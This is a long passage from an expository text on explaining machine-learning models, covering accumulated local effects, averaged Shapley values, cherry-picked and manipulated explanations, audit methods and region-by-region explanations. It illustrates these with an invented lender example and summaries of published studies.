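The ALE curve correctly rises by one point a year. The method never uses an impossible applicant, because it changes each person's value only to the ends of their own interval. Age doesn't distort the result either, because each difference compares versions of the same person at the same age.

Apley tested the method on two strongly correlated features and an outcome equal to the first plus the square of the second. With a decision tree trained on 200 cases, partial dependence greatly overestimated the first feature's effect at low values. Those estimates relied on cases with a low first feature and a high second one, which did not occur in the data. The ALE curve was close to the true effect.

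He then added random noise to the outcome, trained a neural network, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The networks predicted new cases about as well as the noise allowed, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time. Good performance on test data does not rule out this error, because the test data have the same gaps as the training data.

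Correlated features do not always cause trouble. Apley found that partial dependence and ALE gave nearly identical curves for a model of who earned more than $50,000, trained on census records of 30,162 people. ALE took about 9 seconds per curve and partial dependence about 9 minutes, because ALE queries the model twice per person, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence queries it once per person for every point on the curve.

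ALE needs enough cases in each interval to average over. Narrow intervals keep the altered cases realistic but contain fewer people, and Heiß and colleagues found in simulations that ALE was especially sensitive to sample size. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for predicting medical and other outcomes with rules, uses 20 intervals, whereas Apley used 500 for the census data.

### Why accumulated local effects still average

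ALE avoids unrealistic inputs, but step 3 still averages over different people. In every interval of the lender's income range, half the applicants gain from a higher income and half lose the same amount. The average difference is 0, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

If income and district are related, the ALE curve is no longer flat but may be even harder to interpret. Suppose the share of applicants who live in A rises steadily from 0% at the lowest income to 100% at the highest. Half of all applicants still live in each district, so the partial dependence on income stays flat. The ALE curve becomes U-shaped, because most low earners live in B, where a higher income lowers the score, and most high earners live in A, where it raises the score. At Ana's income of -0.25, the ALE curve slopes down at a rate of 0.1, while her own score rises at a rate of 0.4. Every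 applicant's score changes with income in a straight line, so none follows a U.

Apley's example, a model that multiplies two features, behaves in the same way. If the features are unrelated, partial dependence and ALE both give a flat curve for each feature. If they are positively correlated, partial dependence stays flat but ALE gives a U-shaped curve. He thinks it is unclear which is more meaningful, and recommends looking at the two features together when they interact strongly.

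Apley did this for age and working hours in the census data, using a model whose output was the log odds of earning more than $50,000. An increase from 35 to 80 hours a week raised the output by about 0.6 for 75-year-olds, and by about 0.8 more than that for 25-year-olds. Here the single curve for hours showed the correct direction of the effect at every age, but not the correct size. He warns that a plot of the interaction alone, which leaves out the main effect of hours, could suggest that longer hours lower the output for 75-year-olds.

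### Averaged Shapley values

Another common global summary starts from local explanations. The SHAP software computes the Shapley values of every case in the training data and ranks the features by the average size of their values, ignoring signs so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

This works better than partial dependence on the lender's model. Ana's expected score is 0.5 if we know only her income, since she could live in either district, and it is also 0.5 if we know only her district. If we know both, it is 0.40. Each feature therefore contributes 0 if it is added first and -0.10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, -0.05. Across all applicants, the average size of the Shapley value is 0.10 for both income and district, so the regulator would at least learn that both matter.

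Neither the ranking nor the individual Shapley values would show that a higher income counts against people in B. Ana and Ben both have values of -0.05 for income and district, although she needs a higher income and he needs a lower one.

Features with similar Shapley values can also affect predictions in different ways. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, classified features by whether they had the same effect alone as in combination with the case's other features. Across eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values fell into different categories, though the exact share depends on the thresholds that separate the categories. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect of its own, plus an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

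Averaging can also rank a feature that matters a great deal to a few people below one that matters slightly to everyone. If a feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 for 1% of applicants and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.005. A feature that contributes 0.01 to every score would rank higher.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, examined how much such rankings depend on the average. They trained one model on the Adult dataset, census records from 1994, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained another on NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict people's risk of dying. For each, they compared the usual ranking with rankings by three other statistics:

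- the range, from the lowest Shapley value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of people for whom the feature was among the three most important

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by average size but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by average size, yet it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. The red cell count may therefore have had a large effect on the model's predictions for just a few people.

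Any of these statistics can mislead about a small group. The typical range drops the top and bottom 5% of values, so it can leave out everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the data or less. The full range includes them, but an error in one person's data can make it large.

Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the averaged ranking in their work even though some knew its weaknesses. Seven of them returned for a second study, in which they saw the usual ranking first and then all four together. They became less certain that they understood the model, and five said they would investigate features whose rank changed. One found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a missing or mistyped value. Several worried about the time needed to compare four rankings. The study was small, and it didn't test whether the developers' final understanding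 was more accurate. But their added doubt was reasonable, because the first ranking had left out differences that the other three showed.

### Evidence from real data

Opposite effects also occur in real data. *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* describes models that predict people's scores on cognitive tests. Shorter sleep tended to go with worse predicted performance for older participants, and longer sleep with worse predicted performance for younger ones. A single average for sleep would mix these two patterns. The researchers grouped participants by their Shapley values and found four subgroups for one test and six for another. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) used a similar method on simulated data and separated two groups with the same predicted class, in which the two main features pushed the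 prediction in opposite directions.

Averages are particularly weak evidence that a model does not rely on race or sex. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026), a study of patients with long-term sinus inflammation, reports that sex and race had small average Shapley values. Small averages do not rule out large values for some patients. By contrast, the values for household income and insurance varied widely from patient to patient.

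*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a clearer example, using classifiers trained on data in which some racial categories had been merged. Keeping one category separate and combining the others always lowered the average Shapley value of race, which would reassure anyone who looked only at the average. But when the two categories were "Asian" and "everyone else", the value rose among the few people for whom race was the most important feature. The paper concludes that these people were more likely to face discrimination, though the Shapley values alone show only that the classifier relied heavily on race in their cases. Each grouping also had its own classifier, so part of the change may have come from the model rather than from how the explanation summarised it.

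Relying on a global explanation could lead someone to overlook harm, and these studies show that the conditions for this are common enough to check for. None of them follows a model in use and shows that it has happened.

Averages of a model's performance can hide problems too. *CardioMeta* (2026) predicts diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. It distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people about equally well across age groups and sexes, but its predicted risks were less accurate for older people and those on lower incomes. The paper suggests that such groups may need adjusted predictions or different thresholds for action. Partial dependence and ICE curves could not have revealed this, because they do not compare the model's outputs with what happened to the patients.

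## How an explanation can mislead while the model's decisions stay the same

Averaging can unintentionally hide how a model treats a group. An organisation can also deliberately hide how its model treats people, because the model's decisions do not determine what its explanations contain. Two lenders could make identical decisions about every real applicant and still give them different explanations.

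An explanation can mislead partly because a decision usually has several true explanations, and somebody has to pick one. For example, the lender can explain its decision to Ana by citing her income or her district.

The other reason is that many methods query the model on unrealistic inputs, and its decisions about real people do not show how it responds to those inputs. In the employment example, the model returned 0 for anyone who would have started work before the age of 16. A second model that adds age and years of employment for everybody would give each real applicant the same score as the first, so no test on real applicants could tell the two apart. Their partial dependence curves are both correct, but at 30 years of employment the value is 42.5 for the first model and 75 for the second.

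Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a discriminatory model can have innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, and in 2021 that counterfactual explanations can mislead in similar ways. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* showed in 2024 that partial dependence can also be made to mislead.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues give a formal definition of cherry-picking for counterfactuals. They start from a "specification", which consists of the model, the program that searches for counterfactuals, and a rule for ranking the results and breaking ties. If the search involves chance, each random starting point counts as a separate method. Running everything on a case $x$ produces a set of counterfactuals, and the rule gives each one a rank. A provider that reports the counterfactual $e$ has cherry-picked it if

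$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e)>1$$

In other words, the provider's own rule put another counterfactual above the one it reported.

By this definition, the lender may tell Ana about her income and not her district if it ranks counterfactuals by the distance formula, which puts income first. A lender with this rule would never have to mention district to anyone. A refused applicant with income $z$ has to reach an income of 0, at a distance of $|z|/0.5$. Incomes run from -1 to 1, so that distance is at most 2, the same as for a change of district. Income therefore comes first in every refusal letter, apart from a tie at the two extremes, even though a change of district alone would reverse every refusal.

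If the lender prefers to change as few features as possible, the two counterfactuals tie, and the tie-breaking rule determines what every refused applicant is told. Suppose the lender's program finds the same two counterfactuals for Ana, but its rule selects the one that clears the approval threshold by more. The district counterfactual then ranks first, with a score of 0.60 against 0.50 for the income one. If the lender sent her the letter about income, it would be cherry-picking, even though the letter would be word for word the same as before.

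The definition covers a lender that breaks its own rule, but not one whose rule happens to suit it. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it before seeing any results, but they do not address whether it is fair.

### Three levels of access for an auditor

An auditor sees only the specification the provider states. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when a provider leaves out methods it tried, or names a ranking rule it chose after seeing the results. They examine how much an auditor can detect at three levels of access.

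Hinns and colleagues trained a model on census records and used a program called DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals per person, each from a different random seed (the number that starts a random search). Their imaginary provider, Bob, avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When Bob claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, an auditor with full access to the model, code, seeds and ranking rule could repeat the search and see that he often had not.

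When Bob claimed to report the counterfactual that changed the fewest features, his explanations for the first ten people were all consistent with that claim, because so many counterfactuals tied. Eight of his explanations for the first 100 people were inconsistent with it. If 8% of explanations break the stated rule, a random sample of ten has about a 43% chance of containing none of them ($0.92^{10}$). For a sample of 50, the chance is less than 2%. A larger audit would therefore probably have caught Bob, but it could not have caught a provider whose explanations all fitted the stated rule.

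An auditor with partial access, who lacks the seeds or the model itself, for example, can only check whether the explanations look typical. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the search, first with all features allowed to change and then with the sensitive ones held fixed. This made 200 runs, and they averaged each one over the same 500 people.

In 25 of the 100 pairs, DiCE changed fewer features on average when the sensitive features were closed off, although one would expect it to do worse with fewer options. DiCE swaps in values from other people at random, first for one feature, then for two, and stops at the first counterfactual that works, so closing off some features can keep it from trying useless changes. Changing the seed often altered the quality of the explanations as much as closing off the sensitive features did, and changing the version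 of DiCE altered it more than changing the seed. An auditor who looked only at these averages could not tell whether Bob had selected his explanations or had run the program once.

These quality measures were the number of changes, their size and how realistic the result was. None of them counts how often explanations mention sex. If none of the explanations given to 500 people mentioned it, that would be suspicious, but it would not prove anything, because a provider trying to give useful advice may honestly leave out features that people cannot change. The absence could prove something only if the provider had said that every feature was open to change.

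At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations, perhaps because several recipients have pooled their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the model, the method and the ranking rule could be anything, because any letter could then have come from some combination of them. At every level, the auditor can prove that a provider cherry-picked by finding one better counterfactual, but can clear the provider only by ruling out every alternative.

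Pooled letters can still expose a false claim about the type of model. Hinns and colleagues give the example of explanations that no linear model could have produced, and the letters to Ana and Ben are another. Hers says that a higher income would have got her the loan, and his says that a lower one would have. In a linear model, the effect of income has the same sign for everyone, so if the lender claimed to use one, the two letters would show that the claim was false. They would also show that something besides income matters, although neither mentions district. Ana and Ben could soon work out what it was if the model used only two features, but probably not if it used fifty.

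### Why local explanations take so much data to check

One query is enough to check a counterfactual, but a surrogate is meant to describe the model's behaviour for every case in its neighbourhood. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many decisions and explanations an auditor would have to collect. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who share their decisions and explanations. It receives a random sample of real cases, with the decision and explanation for each, but cannot submit its own inputs.

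They treat a local explanation of a case $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ inside that region. The error of the explanation is the share of cases in the region on which the two disagree:

$$L(x)=P\bigl(g_x(X)\neq f(X)\;\big|\;X\in R_x\bigr)$$

The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%, and wants to estimate the share of explanations whose error is at least $\gamma$. The average error is not enough, because it could be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

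To test one explanation, the auditor needs other people from the sample who fall inside its region. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is 1%, a sample of 1,000 puts about ten people in that region. If it is one in a million, the auditor needs a sample of ten million to expect the same ten. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of cases on the order of

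$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the relative error that the auditor will tolerate in the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ the error it will tolerate in the final estimate. Making the regions 100 times smaller makes the second term 100 times larger. They also prove that no cleverer method avoids this. For any auditor with much less data than roughly $1/\lambda$, there is some model, and some set of explanations for it, on which the auditor gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time.

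Regions become tiny as the number of features grows. If 20 features are unrelated and spread evenly, a region that covers half the range of each contains one person in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a more exact example with cases on three nested spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. Any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or has a region that contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

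They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that auditing requires someone with more access to the model. The claim about users is too strong, because their lower bound concerns the worst case. They accept that a method called Anchors, which looks for the largest region in which the decision stays mostly the same, can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns. The nested spheres are also artificial. But a lender's customers would not know whether they were facing the worst case, so they could not rely on a sample of ordinary size.

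An explanation that passes this check may still be unfaithful to the model, because the check compares only outputs. The check also does not apply to Shapley values, because they do not include a region or a rule that predicts decisions.

### Detecting manipulated explanations

Recent work on detection deals mainly with unrealistic inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation on real cases only. Its method, AXE, works on explanations that rank features by importance.

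1. Take the feature or features that the explanation ranks highest for a case.
2. Find the real cases that are most similar on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Predict the model's decision on the case from its decisions on those neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case. The share of correct predictions is the explanation's score.

The tests of AXE covered ten set-ups, using data on credit, reoffending and local crime rates. In each, the model decided by race or gender alone, but other people had manipulated it so that LIME or SHAP attributed its decisions to something else. In all ten, AXE scored the true explanation at least 0.955 and the misleading ones at most 0.765. Two older measures alter a case's features and measure how far the model's output changes. One failed in three set-ups and the other in seven, a combined error rate of 50%. Because both query the model on altered cases,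 the manipulation that misled LIME and SHAP could distort their results too.

Ten out of ten is a good result against one known kind of manipulation, but the models were easy cases because a single feature determined their decisions. On the lender's model, AXE would give "income" and "district" about 50% each if it used one feature at a time. Half of the applicants with an income like Ana's live in district B, where the lender approves them, and half of those in her own district have incomes above 0. AXE also measures how well a feature predicts decisions, not whether the model uses it, so a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

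Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, noticed that as manipulation became more accurate, SHAP began to go wrong early but got worse slowly, while LIME held up for longer and then failed abruptly. They combined the methods by multiplying the LIME and SHAP weights for each feature. On the COMPAS data, the combined explanation held up for about as long as LIME and then declined gradually, as SHAP did.

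This gives some temporary protection against manipulation aimed at either method, but Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it against manipulation aimed at the combination. They also did not check how well it explains a model that has not been manipulated. Multiplying the weights also loses information. Ana's Shapley value for income is -0.05. If LIME gave income a negative weight too, the product would be positive, and a reader could no longer tell which way income had pushed her score.

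### Proving that a lender followed the procedure

Another approach is to make the company prove that it did what it claimed. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, point out that a company with a secret model could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, swap models after an audit, or choose favourable settings for LIME. Their system uses cryptography to prevent this without revealing the model.

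1. The lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It commits to a secret random number as well, and to the settings for LIME unless these are public.
2. An applicant sends her details and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which artificial variants LIME will use.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, and reveals nothing more about the weights.
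4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

The second step removes some of the freedom that Hinns and colleagues describe. The lender cannot control the applicant's number, so it cannot keep rerunning LIME to get the result it likes best.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, including two on credit. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the lender needed at most about 90 seconds to produce a proof, and the applicant needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. A lender could wait that long for a loan decision, but the experiments do not show how long the proof would take for a much larger network. The cryptography also required them to round the networks' weights, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

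The proof guarantees that LIME ran correctly, but not that its output describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a company from training a model to produce harmless-looking explanations. The company would commit to that model, run LIME on it honestly and pass every check. They suggest that ruling this out would require another proof showing how the company trained the model.

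AXE does not use the model's answers to unrealistic inputs, but a provider can still choose among valid explanations. ExpProof restricts that choice but still uses whatever the committed model returns for LIME's artificial variants. Nobody has yet tested the two together.

Both also assume that the auditor sees the model's ordinary behaviour, but companies usually know when they are being audited and could answer the auditor differently from everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol with "oblivious" queries, a term from cryptography for exchanges in which one side does not learn what the other has asked for. The protocol aims to make manipulation much easier to detect after the audit, with little extra burden on the auditor and no change to the model. This general method for auditing models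 would make honest answers more likely, but the auditor would still have to decide which questions to ask.

### Fixed procedures and access to the model

Hinns and colleagues think it is better to limit a provider's choices in advance than to look for signs of cherry-picking afterwards. They recommend that providers disclose all their settings and seeds, and report how much computation they used in steps rather than minutes, so that others can repeat it on different hardware. Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should fix the seeds or require an average over several. They also want each industry, such as banking, to agree on standard methods and ranking rules.

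Reproducing an explanation shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may still have tried other procedures. This is much less of a problem if an outside body chooses the procedure before the provider has any results. The provider can still experiment with its model, but it can no longer pick the method or ranking rule that gives the most flattering letters.

A standard can also have gaps. If a regulator made every lender use the distance formula, the invented lender would comply and still never mention district. To prevent this, the regulator would have to name the features it considers important and require every letter to state whether changing any one of them alone would have reversed the decision. Ana's letter would then have to mention district B.

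Access to the model solves more of the problem, because the auditor no longer depends on the provider's explanations. A regulator with access to the lender's model could enter Ana's details with her district changed, get a score of 0.60, and know that district made the difference. That takes one query, whereas a group of applicants might have to compare many letters to learn the same thing. But even an honest auditor with access will get a misleading result from running LIME or drawing a partial dependence curve on a manipulated model, because both methods use unrealistic inputs. The auditor can avoid this by querying the model on real cases, or on altered cases that could plausibly occur.

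### Explanations from people with something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem stems from the relationship between the people involved. In a "cooperative" setting, everyone wants the explanation to be as informative as possible. A developer looking for faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself, and a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it. In an "adversarial" setting, such as a refused loan, the recipient may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the lender has an incentive to give one that nobody can contest.

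Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation methods leave so many choices open that a lender can influence its explanations undetected. They think testing the explanations does little to help. An outsider with limited access can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that local explanations of black boxes are pointless or even harmful in such settings. Anyone who wants to leave the lender no discretion should insist on a model that is readable or otherwise constrained.

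The argument is persuasive when an explanation clears the provider. Ana's letter about income is no evidence that the lender ignores her district, because the lender would have sent the same letter if it did use her district. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further and calls the risk structural, because no method that explains a black box after the fact can certify that the model is fair. But the argument is weaker when an explanation counts against the provider. If the lender told Ana that she would have got the loan in district B, she would have good reason to believe it, because the lender had nothing to gain by making this up and a single query to the model would confirm it.

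The advice to test decisions directly also leaves a place for explanations. When the regulator changes Ana's district and records the new score, the result is a counterfactual explanation, and it is trustworthy because the regulator chose which input to change.

Bordt and colleagues limit their case to local explanations, but the same conflict of interest arises with global ones. US insurance regulators expect insurers that use tree-based models to supply plots of how each feature relates to the outcome, according to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*. An insurer has as much reason to make its model look good in a plot as a lender has in a letter. The lender in the invented example could show a regulator its accurate, flat income curve and leave out the individual lines that cross.

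Any explanation that an interested party supplies therefore has this weakness, but local explanations give that party more opportunities to mislead. The lender chooses an explanation separately for each applicant, each applicant sees only her own letter, and an explanation that covers few people is hard to check. A global surrogate covers everyone, so a regulator can test it on any sample of cases. With 1,000 random cases, the regulator could estimate how often the surrogate agrees with the model to within about three percentage points, although a high overall rate could still hide poor agreement within a small group.

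Even a readable model needs some checking, because a lender could publish one model and use another, but that fraud is much easier to discover. If the lender published its two lines, Ana could enter her income and district, get 0.40, and check whether that matched the score and decision she had received.

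## Explaining a model region by region

A regulator with access to the lender's model could draw one income curve for all applicants, which would be flat, or a separate curve for each applicant, which would be unreadable. The regulator could also divide the applicants into a few regions in which income affects everyone's score in much the same way, and draw one curve per region. Each curve would cover fewer people, but together they would cover everybody. This eases the trade-off between simplicity, accuracy and scope if a few regions are enough.

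### Finding the regions

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe a procedure called GADGET that finds such regions.

1. Choose which features to explain and which features may define the regions. The two lists can be the same.
2. For each feature to explain, compute its effect on every case, for example as an ICE curve shifted so that it averages 0.
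3. Measure the spread of these curves by adding up their squared distances from the average curve.
4. Try every way of dividing the cases in two by a single feature, such as age up to 32 and over 32. Measure the spread again within each part, and keep the split that leaves the smallest total.
5. Repeat this within each part. Stop at a maximum number of successive splits, when a region would contain too few cases, or when a further split would achieve much less than the one before.
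6. Draw the average curve for each region.

The procedure also works with Shapley values or with the differences used to compute accumulated local effects. An earlier version, *REPID* (2022), used only ICE curves and found regions for one feature at a time.

In the lender example, splitting by district puts all the rising lines in one region and all the falling lines in the other. The heterogeneity of income drops from about 0.23 to 0, and two exact lines, 0.5 + 0.4z and 0.5 - 0.4z, replace the flat curve. Splitting at an income of 0 would only halve the heterogeneity, so GADGET would split by district.

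Herbinger and colleagues also trained a model to reproduce the COMPAS risk ratings (high or low) of 3,373 black and white defendants. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for black defendants than for white ones, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants first by age and then by number of previous offences, and the four resulting regions removed 86% of the spread. Race and sex made little difference in two of the regions, but noticeably more among people under 32 with few previous offences and among people over 32 with many. An auditor who saw only the overall averages would have underestimated the gaps in those two groups. These results come from the researchers' imitation of COMPAS and may not hold for COMPAS itself.

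### Regions where explanation methods agree

Explanation methods often give different answers about the same case because they treat interactions differently. The table shows how much Ana's expected score changes if we learn her income before or after her district, along with the Shapley value of her income.

| Contribution of Ana's income | Among all applicants | Within district A |
|---|---|---|
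| Learned first | 0 | -0.10 |
| Shapley value | -0.05 | -0.10 |
| Learned last | -0.10 | -0.10 |

The three methods give different results when they compare her with all applicants, but agree when they compare her only with people in her own district. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, search for regions where the methods agree. They prove that if two methods differ only in how they treat interactions, any disagreement between them comes from interactions. In regions where the methods agree, a regulator does not have to decide which one to believe.

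GRANITE can also look for regions where features are unrelated, so that ordinary and conditional partial dependence agree. In the hospital example, the two methods gave different figures for smoking (2 and 3 days), but they both give 2 days when applied only to the 60-year-olds, Dev and Elena.

One test of GRANITE used bicycle-rental data and three types of model. GRANITE chose the regions using training data, and the remaining disagreement was measured on new data. With up to two regions, 26% to 30% of the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence remained. With up to eight, only 3% to 4% did. Eight regions left 11% to 16% of the disagreement between ordinary and conditional partial dependence. The regions therefore also reduced disagreement on data not used to choose them, but these figures all come from one dataset.

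### Local explanations that mix regions

A local explanation of a case can include effects from a region the case doesn't belong to. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) demonstrates this with a two-region model of six unrelated features, each spread evenly from -1 to 1. If the sixth feature is 0 or less, the output is the first feature plus the second. Otherwise, it is the third plus the fourth.

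A case in the first regime might have a first feature of 0.2 and a third of 0.8. The model does not use the third feature for this case, so changing it alone would never change the output. But if we reveal the third feature before the sixth, we don't yet know which regime applies, so the expected output rises by half of 0.8, which is 0.4. If we reveal it after the sixth, the expected output stays the same. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. The first feature adds 0.1 if revealed before the sixth and 0.2 if revealed after, so its Shapley value is 0.15, which is lower than the third feature's even though the model uses the first feature and not the third.

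The arithmetic is correct because the sixth feature gets an offsetting -0.2. The values explain how this case differs from the average over both regimes, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model used here.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, trains one model on all the features and others that each leave one feature out. For every case, it records how much each omission worsens the prediction. It then groups cases with similar records and explains each case by its group's averages. It needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so it avoids querying a model with unrealistic inputs. However, it describes the newly trained models, not the original one.

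Over 50 runs on the two-regime model, 97% of the features R-LOCO ranked highest were ones the model had used for the case, compared with 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME. On a model with more complicated interactions, R-LOCO's figure fell to 67%, against 44% for both others. It rose to 94% when the researchers supplied the correct groups, so R-LOCO's performance depends heavily on the quality of the grouping. These tests suit R-LOCO well, because the researchers built the models out of distinct regimes.

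R-LOCO would fail on the invented lender's model, which has the same form as Amoukou and Brunel's own counterexample. If either income or district is left out, the best prediction for any applicant is 0.5. Ana and Ben therefore both get a squared error of (0.40 - 0.50)² = 0.01 for each feature, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two districts. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording whether the output is above or below the prediction made without the feature, but it is 0.10 below for both features and both people, so Ana and Ben would still look identical. GADGET separates them because it compares whole lines, which slope in opposite directions.

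### Building the regions into the model

A lender could also train a model that has regions from the start. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes one such type, called CALM. An ordinary additive model has one curve for each feature, but CALM can have several, and simple conditions on other features determine which applies. The invented lender's model has this form, with two income curves and a condition on district.

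Training starts with a black box, which is used only to find the regions. A search like GADGET's proposes regions separately for each feature and keeps those that help most to reproduce the black box's predictions. The algorithm then fits the curves to the real outcomes. The finished model makes the predictions itself, so it doesn't need to imitate another model faithfully.

CALM was more accurate than a standard additive model on 11 of 24 real datasets and about equal on the other 13. It needed only about eight extra curves on average. On 15 of the datasets, it was less accurate than XGBoost, a widely used black box that combines many decision trees. Where XGBoost beat the additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. These results are newer evidence on Rudin's claim that readable models predict as well as black boxes on tabular data. They support the claim on nine datasets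 and count against it on the other 15, at least for this kind of readable model.

In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with a model that shows interactions as coloured surfaces. The study used only one dataset, and everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may have affected the scores.

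Changing one feature can also switch which curve applies to another. In the rental model, temperature has one curve for the early morning and another for the rest of the day. Someone who used only the hour curve to predict the change in rentals from 6 to 7 o'clock would be wrong by 36 to 334 rentals. The plots mark the points where a switch occurs with a dotted line.

### Summarising local explanations by group

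We can also reach the level of regions by starting from local explanations. Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed in 2020 to summarise counterfactuals for groups of people. In the lender example, a single statement covers every refusal, because anyone with an income of exactly 0 gets approved. But this hides the fact that applicants in A would have to earn more and those in B less. Grouping the refused applicants by district gives two more informative rules:

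- In district A, raise your income to at least 0.
- In district B, lower your income to 0 or less.

A regulator can check such a rule by entering the change into the model for a sample of refused applicants and counting the approvals. But if few applicants lived in B and the lender gave everyone the rule for A, the overall success rate could be high even though the rule worked for nobody in B. Like individual counterfactuals, the rules also don't describe how scores vary among approved applicants.

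Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show in *EXSUM* why generalisations from local explanations must be checked. They studied a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. The rule that even more positive words, such as "flawless", have values at least that high was correct only 3.1% of the time. To make it correct 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between -0.01 and 1, which shows little more than that such words seldom count against a positive verdict. They therefore score each rule on how many words it covers, how often it is right and how precise it is. The same measures would suit group summaries of counterfactuals.

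### When regions multiply

A few regions are enough only if effects change abruptly and depend on few other features. Suppose the effect of income grew steadily with years of employment. Dividing the range of employment into ten equal regions would reduce the spread in income's slopes within each region to a tenth, but each boundary would suggest a sudden change that the model does not contain. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work on GRANITE and suggest showing the joint effect of some pairs of features as a surface instead. This let them split the rental data only by working day and plot hour and temperature together.

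Interactions among many features are harder to handle because each additional yes-or-no condition can double the number of regions. Herbinger and colleagues tried GADGET on a spam filter with 57 features. They first selected 12 features that appeared to interact, and GADGET then found five regions that removed 67% of the spread. They describe this as reducing the number of plots from 57 to 12, but with one curve per region, those 12 plots can contain 60 curves.

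A search that makes one split at a time can also miss regions altogether. In the earlier example, the effect of income depended on marital status and home ownership together. Splitting by either one alone would not reduce the spread, although splitting by both would remove it. CALM requires every split to reduce the spread by more than 5%, so it would make no splits and would average the opposite effects.

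*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) partly addresses the growth in regions. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have about a million endpoints, but each person follows only one path of 20 answers. The paper's algorithm works out the path for one case without building the whole tree. Everyone's explanation then comes from the same tree, and a regulator could ask to see its first few levels. The whole tree would still be too large for anyone to read, which is the same difficulty the regulator would have with a lender's hundreds of rules. The algorithm's guarantee covers most cases, not all, and it assumes unrelated yes-or-no features whose two values are equally common, which is rarely true of data on real applicants.

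### Who chooses the splits

The result can depend heavily on which features the analyst allows to define the regions. For the rental data, Herbinger and colleagues chose features with a test that retrains the model on shuffled outcomes to see how much spread would arise by chance. Only hour and working day passed. Allowed just these two, GADGET split the data once, by working day, and removed 88% of the spread. When the researchers also allowed temperature because it seemed relevant, GADGET split the working days again and reduced the spread for the hour by a further 15%.

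A lender could exploit this freedom by allowing GADGET to split only by income. The best split would be at 0, but each half would still contain equal numbers of rising and falling lines, so both regional curves would be flat. The score, which measures how much of the spread was removed, would still be 87.5% for income. Each line would have half as many points, at a quarter of the squared distance from the average, leaving an eighth of the original total. The regional curves may therefore describe no one even when the score is high. A regulator could guard against this by choosing the permitted features itself and looking at some individual lines within each region.

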